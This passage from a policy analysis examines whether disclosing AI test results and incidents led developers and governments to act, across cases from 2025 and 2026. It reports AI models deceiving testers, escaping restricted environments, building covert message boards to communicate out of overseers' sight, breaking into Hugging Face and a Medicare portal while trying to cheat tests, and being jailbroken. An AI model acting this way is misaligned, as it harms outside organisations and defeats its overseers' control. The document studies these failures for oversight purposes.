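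The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, repeatedly grades companies on a wider set of practices. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. As with the transparency index, some companies were willing to disclose more to the organization grading them.

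The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* ranked Anthropic first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's rank also depends on how its rivals did, and this edition covered nine companies instead of eight. Grades were much higher for openness than for preparation against catastrophe. The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for "existential safety" was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F in that category.

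OpenAI may have changed its practices as well as its disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to a broader set of evaluations and its work with a range of outside testers. But new laws and OpenAI's own concerns about its models also gave it reasons to test more, so the index may have had little effect on its testing.

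Companies backed away from their strongest promises despite repeated grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Graders can detect such changes by comparing the old and new public policies, but they can't tell from the policies whether a company would have paused under the old one, or whether it trained any model differently after dropping the promise.

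## Cases in which results changed what a developer did

Some companies have published what they did after a bad result on a particular model. These accounts include details that policies and grades leave out, such as which dataset the engineers put back into training or how long a training run was paused. Nearly all concern Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to publish about themselves.

### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo's advice

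The most detailed account of a finding made partway through training concerns Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company tested checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and hired Apollo Research to test an early one for deception and sabotage, in case its own staff had missed something.

Apollo reported that this checkpoint strategically deceived people more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint "either internally or externally" because the rate of deception was so high.

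Anthropic had already noticed much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to the checkpoint's willingness to obey harmful system prompts (system prompts are the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). In most of its tests, Apollo used the system prompt to tell the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so the tests were likely to expose this flaw. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It put the dataset back and, because it doubted that the omission was the whole cause, changed its alignment training in several other ways.

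The repairs seem to have worked against the problem Anthropic was targeting. In one test, the system prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early checkpoints almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models had.

However, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, which produced 414 transcripts for the final version, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. That is reasonable evidence, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have been a better check. Anthropic's staff had worked with their own audits throughout fine-tuning, and Apollo's tests could have shown whether the fix also worked in scenarios the staff hadn't designed.

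Other problems were found too late to fix fully. If Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added a targeted fix only "very late in training", so the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic accepted the risk because the model rarely started such an attempt and the company trusted its own security to stop one.

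In another case, an early checkpoint sometimes imitated a fictional deceptive AI. About 150,000 published transcripts from one of Anthropic's experiments had ended up in the pre-training data. Taking them out would have meant repeating pre-training, so Anthropic trained the model to answer the prompts in those transcripts the way an older Claude model would. This removed most of the behaviour, but Anthropic can no longer rely on tests related to that experiment for this model.

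Interim results also affected the terms on which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Different checkpoints were strongest in different areas, so Anthropic's chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust received a report with scores for the final candidate and every other checkpoint the company had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore released the model with stricter protections than any earlier Claude model had, without having established that they were needed.

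Apollo's influence is hard to isolate because Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its own tests and would probably have retrained the model anyway. Apollo's blunt advice may have made the work more urgent, but Anthropic gives no dates for Apollo's test or for the repairs, so the order of events is partly a guess.

### Flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI had not known about either flaw. CAISI used early access to the product to learn how the system fitted together, then tested the released version in July 2025. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session and impersonate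 the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

In this case the disclosure very probably caused the repair, since OpenAI could hardly have fixed flaws it didn't know about. But the repair concerned the security of a product that was already public, not the model's training, and a company that will patch software in a day may still refuse to lose 12 days of reinforcement learning.

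The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave OpenAI results earlier, while the safeguards it was testing were unfinished. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained some of the programs that flag dangerous content, called classifiers. UK AISI then tested the new version.

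By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated methods to find an attack that worked across the whole system, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they succeeded. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. The repeated testing makes this more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison would, although a tester who helps design fixes for three months may come to see them favourably.

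OpenAI was also getting results from other testers. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to misuse ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of those attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers wrote fixes before launch.

### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure the AI agents inside the company. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. METR (2026) reported that Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses and that Anthropic had patched some of them by the time of publication. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

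This case is fairly good evidence that an outsider's findings can lead a developer to fix problems, because the weaknesses were new and METR, not Anthropic, published the result. METR did not claim that Anthropic had patched all the weaknesses. The work concerned the controls around a model already in use, so it could not show whether Anthropic would change a training run on an assessor's advice.

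METR also used these findings, which came from a narrow test of one company's monitoring, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed whether agents inside several AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR thought it plausible that they could.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

Between May and September 2026, OpenAI restricted or stopped work on its own models several times. One of the earliest cases involved a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's planned evaluations had missed its failures. In one failure, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. Other people copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it.

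OpenAI suspended internal access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access for staff, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

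No outsider appears to have been involved in this decision. Staff saw the failures, and the company acted before it told the public. The case is therefore evidence that it helps to learn about a problem early, but not that it helps to tell a regulator. The response was also narrow, because OpenAI did not apply the new safeguards to all of its internal tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI published its account of the long-running model, its investigators linked unusual activity on its own network to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models responsible had been taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI (2026) explained the next day that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off during the test to measure the most the models could do.

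The trouble had started while OpenAI was running reinforcement learning in May and June on several research models that it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service. Agents that were supposed to work separately gradually turned the service into a message board, and some also reached the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a security incident in the same service on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant.

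The security team rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after staff had seen the first signs. The company began stopping the test runs that day, and later encrypted the main research model and withdrew it from use.

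Someone at OpenAI learned of a worrying observation while the models were still in training, but almost nothing changed as a result. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It has since promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

OpenAI also later found a warning in the training data that nobody had looked for at the time. In one run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. If the people who approved the July tests had seen a chart of either rate in June, they might have been alarmed.

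OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and an unfamiliar attack would be harder to detect.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI brought in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, while its own investigation was still going on. They worked at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

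The visits themselves are a small example of disclosure changing what a developer did. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days. It invited the investigators back after they raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and again after their second report noted that the data were incomplete. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The public report rested on better evidence because OpenAI had responded to criticism that only it could read at the time.

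The investigation provides much less evidence on whether OpenAI's training improved. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, and earlier incidents during training and the company's planned repairs were out of scope. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators also could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions they had marked.

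OpenAI's main decisions also came too early for this report to have caused them. Wijk and colleagues published it on 26 August, eight days after the company announced its pause in reinforcement learning. Their private drafts may have had some influence, since OpenAI's technical report drew partly on their work.

### Astra's test results and the pause announced in August

The finding about Astra's hacking ability is the closest real counterpart to the invented run's score of 55, because it came from a capability test on a model OpenAI was still developing. Internal evaluations over a few days in early August showed a large advance, and on the night of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. OpenAI paused internal work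 on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This rule was written before the test, and OpenAI responded within a day of the conclusion, so the result very probably caused at least the new restrictions on Astra.

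OpenAI strengthened security before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on an older public test but might have seen the answers, so OpenAI then tested it on 20 recently disclosed software flaws. Experts also tested it against well-protected systems. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Waiting for that confirmation would have left weaker security in place for more than three weeks.

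The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to attribute. OpenAI announced it on 18 August and gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the halt to July. If that is right, the pause began before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, so that conclusion could only have prolonged the pause or added conditions to it. *Path to Astra* also describes the pause as following the Hugging Face incident. Yet according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

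The company plausibly meant that the incident stopped the training and the test result then led to stricter restrictions on Astra. It may instead have meant that the incident only sped up work it had already planned.

OpenAI made a substantial change in response. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation, and estimates that this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights.) If a company had no spare chips, a job that consisted entirely of inference would take about 20% longer. The 20 days of reinforcement learning in the hypothetical run would grow to somewhat less than 24, because part of that time goes into adjusting the weights.

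OpenAI held its largest run for longer than the two-week pause and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It also reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards did so in 56% of attempts. But OpenAI had focused its training on this kind of behaviour, and the test came from the same incident, so Astra's result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations that look different.

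The Critical finding delayed Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking skills.

### The September pause

The next stoppage followed an incident at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent doing an information-retrieval task got around the network restrictions in its training environment and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's account, says that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then blocked the route in two separate layers of its defences. However, the headline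 of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed.

In July, agents were active for 11 days after regaining internet access before an alarm led OpenAI to them. In September, an alarm came within 15 minutes. The September escape was much simpler, so the two times aren't strictly comparable, but the quick alarm suggests that the monitoring OpenAI added over the summer was useful. This is better evidence than the company's estimate about Hugging Face because the September escape was new.

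OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its latest models. It decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, because the agent had escaped even though the run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape. Of the responses described here, abandoning a run differs most from retraining a model until it passes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. If OpenAI's dates for the pause are correct, training had already been stopped for five days by then, so the disclosure can't have caused the pause. Condon's report presents the pause as coming just after the disclosure because the public learned of it hours later that day.

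Pressure earlier that month might have made OpenAI more willing to pause training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had already discussed a joint pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, after several employees had resigned. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training may free chips for paying customers, which would make it less costly than it appears.

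Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Researchers inside the company had raised the concern. Jain's statement included neither the score nor the bar, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the model had fallen short.

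### Whether disclosure caused the changes

| Case | How the problem came to light | First response | Time taken | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Tests by Anthropic and Apollo | More fine-tuning | Before release | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI's test | Security repair | One business day | OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards | UK AISI's repeated tests | Repairs and retesting | During three months of testing | OpenAI |
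| Anthropic's monitoring | METR's onsite test | Some patches | By publication | METR |
| Long-running model | Staff use | Access paused | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Early message board | Staff observation | No effective response | About seven weeks until the alarm | OpenAI |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Security alarm | Tests stopped | Same day | OpenAI |
| Astra's hacking ability | Planned tests | Some work paused | One day | OpenAI |
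| September escape | Automatic monitoring | Training paused | Same day, by OpenAI's dates | OpenAI |

Disclosure to an outsider rarely stopped a model's training or use. OpenAI withdrew the long-running model and began both of its company-wide training pauses after models had done something wrong in real use or during training. The exception is Astra, where a planned test led OpenAI to suspend part of the work. OpenAI usually learned of the problem before the public did, but Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

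Outside testers have the clearest effect when they find a new problem that is cheap to fix, as CAISI and METR did. The most expensive changes, such as abandoning a training run, followed information the company had found itself. This may be because companies listen less to outsiders when a lot of money is at stake. But outsiders have also had few chances to recommend such changes, because companies mostly let them examine released products, safeguards or past incidents.

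Incidents also create pressures that a test score doesn't. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed incidents of their own, and members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Without these pressures, OpenAI might have responded less strongly to the same test result.

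Anthropic also changed its training after incidents, though Axios reports that it saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three in which its models had reached outside systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the set-up of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Anthropic's incidents happened in external test environments with misconfigured networks, whereas OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own systems.

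The published cases almost certainly exaggerate how often developers respond to worrying results. Suppose developers get 100 such results and act on 30 of them. If they publish 80% of the cases in which they acted and 5% of those in which they didn't, the public will see 24 responses and three or four failures to respond. Developers would then seem to act about 87% of the time rather than 30%.

Outside investigators also have reasons to be gentle. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that while drafting and editing they kept in mind that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

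The warning that OpenAI's staff saw in late May is the only clear example here of a result that led to no effective response. It became public because the same kind of behaviour later ended in an attack on another company. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the warning might never have been made public.

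## Cases in which results or incidents reached a government

OpenAI and Anthropic decided how to respond to most of the findings described so far, but in 2026 the US government began to make some of these decisions. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. British and Australian officials had less control because they depended on American companies for access and information.

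### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

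Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The evidence concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

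A test result therefore prompted the order, but it was weak evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the test result, but other researchers could check its claims by running the same prompts on the other models.

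The US government and UK AISI had a chance to find the problem before launch, when they were among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The Amazon technique was much narrower, and the US government learned of it from a third party.

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The order very probably led to the new classifier, since Anthropic considered the behaviour routine defensive work and would otherwise have had little reason to hurry. But the classifier is separate from the model, and Anthropic described no change to the training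 of Fable 5.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

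Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

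OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict the model, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. If so, the request changed the launch. This would also make it one of the few cases with public evidence of what the developer would otherwise have done. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved.

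An unnamed source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had been seeing previews for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the strongest version was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. But that version had not produced a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers, and OpenAI placed it below its Critical level.

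None of these accounts mentions a government test that the model failed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so the request may have been a way to gain time for testing.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but objected to making such reviews the default. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Iwry as calling the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to doubt that it could safely refuse. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release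 before that order, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation.

### The request to let American agencies test first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

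Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. But Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so the institute may have lost access because of that broader restriction. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

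The order of testing matters because the American review comes so late. If UK AISI had to wait while American testers used the full 30 days allowed by the voluntary framework, it would receive the model on the day of its release to trusted partners. That wait could rule out the kind of repeated testing that UK AISI did on GPT-5's unfinished safeguards, even if Britain eventually got full access.

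The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request within three weeks. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relays that report without confirmation from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

During UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. It responded by building new network controls and live monitoring. Giving governments earlier access therefore also adds places where an unfinished model could cause harm.

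### The Medicare breach

On 18 June an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible, heard about it 84 days later. The dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's account.

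| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the access | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

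The model had found a way to make the government's server run instructions without a password. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia about this until September, so the agency had no warning to close the gap before someone else used it. The agency also could not ask OpenAI to keep records or stop similar tests while the activity was recent.

A late report also makes it harder to establish what happened. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, and investigators were still checking this in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached personal records.

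A strict reporting deadline would have removed less than a third of the delay. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied from the day OpenAI discovered the breach, Australia would have learned of the breach about three weeks sooner, but still two months after it happened and too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved much more time. After it heard, the Australian government took another 12 days to ask its first question, longer than the eight days left in the invented training run after the score of 55.

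OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It would have avoided choosing between speed and accuracy if it had sent a short notice first and a fuller report later.

### A demand for faster reports

On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form. Officials had processed none of them. The next day the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. It named no penalty for failing to do so, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

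The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of the leaders is to build a system for early warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The planned system seems to concern things that have gone wrong, so, as under the state laws, a high test score alone might not qualify.

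### Whether officials acted while training continued

| Model | Stage when officials acted or were told | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released three days earlier | Ordered Anthropic to restrict access |
| GPT-5.6 | About to launch | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | Available to selected US organisations | Asked for US testing before British testing |
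| Model in the Medicare breach | Research model, 84 days after the breach | Began an investigation |
| Model that filed visa forms | In testing, up to five months after the event | Told all companies to report incidents |

None of these cases shows a government changing a training run in progress. GPT-5.6 comes closest, because officials were seeing previews a month before launch, when post-training may still have been under way, but their request concerned who could use the model. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing training and evaluation activity, but it is unclear from the accounts whether the model was being trained or evaluated at the time. Governments may have intervened in other runs confidentially.

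The US review isn't designed to catch problems during training. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, not early checkpoints (Nolan). The government therefore probably wouldn't see the invented company's model on day 82 unless the company volunteered it.

### Acting sooner or testing less

The two June interventions partly support the argument that early information helps governments. Officials who had seen GPT-5.6 in advance could limit its launch before customers depended on it. With Fable 5, they acted on a report that surfaced after release, and Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. But the government had also tested Fable 5 before launch, so early access helps only if the tests find the problem and officials decide in advance what would make them act.

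The opposing argument is that developers who expect restrictions will test less or report later. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. If a minor finding can close a product for 19 days, a company has a reason not to look for one. Another possible drawback of the US review is that companies might have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the 30 days, Nolan reports. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a concern in the industry that companies that were not briefed on the secret framework won't volunteer for it.

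These are arguments about incentives, and none of the cases shows a developer cancelling or postponing a test because it feared a government's response. Anthropic instead responded to the June order by publicly offering officials more access and inviting outside researchers to submit new jailbreaks, although it did so as it was regaining permission to sell its models. OpenAI's delay over Medicare isn't good evidence for the argument either, since the company gave a different reason for waiting. However, a company that dropped a test out of such fear would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

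A duty to report flaws could give a company a financial reason to avoid testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and that finding it before launch saves $50 million in repairs. After subtracting its cost, the test saves the company $4 million on average. Now suppose the company must report any flaw it finds, and half of the reports lead to a restriction that costs it $200 million. The expected cost of restrictions is $10 million, so the company loses $6 million on average by running the test.

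That comparison assumes that nobody else will find the flaw. If outsiders might find it after launch, and the government would be just as likely to impose the same restriction, the company does better by testing whenever the chance that outsiders find the flaw is above 60%. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of Fable 5's release. The more often outsiders find flaws, the less a developer gains by not looking. Governments could strengthen the incentive to test by treating a flaw that a company reports early more leniently than one it missed or concealed.

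## Where the comparison with other contests holds and where it fails

A company that can choose whether to test a model has an option that contestants in the experiments lacked. The students in Lyon could not skip the scoring or change the sums, and their mistakes harmed nobody outside the room. Findings about interim scores apply to AI only where developers face choices similar to the contestants'.

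### Six features of a contest

| Feature | Contests in the experiments | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | The organiser sets it | The company sets it and can move it |
| One prize | Usually only the winner gains | Several companies can sell models at once |
| Common score | The same scale for everyone | Some shared public tests, many private ones |
| Neutral scorer | An organiser, a computer or judges | Often the developer |
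| Effort as the only choice | Mostly how hard to try and when to stop | Also what to train, what to test and which version to release |
| Harm confined to contestants | Losers lose time or money | Outsiders can be hurt |

A developer has more ways to respond to poor results when the training run has no fixed end. A trailing Kaggle team must improve before the closing date or give up, but OpenAI could delay GPT-6.1 Astra when the model fell short. The calculation that put the most influential report near day 76 of a 90-day contest also fails if the company can extend the run.

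Second place is also worth more in AI than it was in the Abu Dhabi auction. A bidder who couldn't win the 20 dirhams had no reason to keep paying, but a developer that is behind can still sell its model and may take the lead within months. Trailing developers will therefore probably drop out less often than trailing bidders did.

The scorer's independence is the weakest part of the comparison. Even outside evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints through an API, according to Charnock and colleagues. An API lets them send prompts and read answers, but the developer chooses which version responds.

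### What carries over

Developers react to their standing relative to rivals. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's policy made its commitment on pausing depend partly on how far ahead it was. Contest research is a reasonable guide to why a company might do this, but it can't predict how much caution a company will give up for a given lead.

Developers that are slightly behind may also take more risks, as weightlifters just behind the leaders did. A shorter safety review does a company little harm if nothing goes wrong, and might bring the launch forward by a week. But none of the published cases from 2025 and 2026 shows a developer cutting a test because it learned it was behind.

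There is better evidence that visible scores draw effort towards whatever they measure, because some of it is about what AI developers have done. Companies entered several private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, and published new information when it was requested for the transparency index.

### What a fighter can and can't change

A fighter who trails 20–18 after two of three rounds can win the last by the usual 10–9 and still lose 29–28. Under open scoring, the fighter would know to go for a knockout. In *Outcome certainty in MMA*, Paul Gift, an economist and former mixed martial arts official, looked for such changes in tactics in Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) bouts from 2016 to 2023.

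The UFC doesn't announce scores during a bout, so Gift compared bouts in which all three judges had one fighter ahead 20–18 with bouts in which the judges disagreed. In the unanimous bouts, both fighters could probably tell who was ahead. According to Combat Sports Law's *Study* (2025), leaders did not ease off on any of 11 measures. Trailing fighters threw as many strikes as usual but attempted fewer takedowns, perhaps because knockouts start three times as often when both fighters are standing.

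This is only indirect evidence about disclosure, because nobody told the fighters their scores, and they may have guessed wrong. The Ring recalled a 2013 boxing match in which one judge had Canelo Álvarez nine points ahead after eight rounds, while the broadcaster's unofficial scoring put the lead at about one point.

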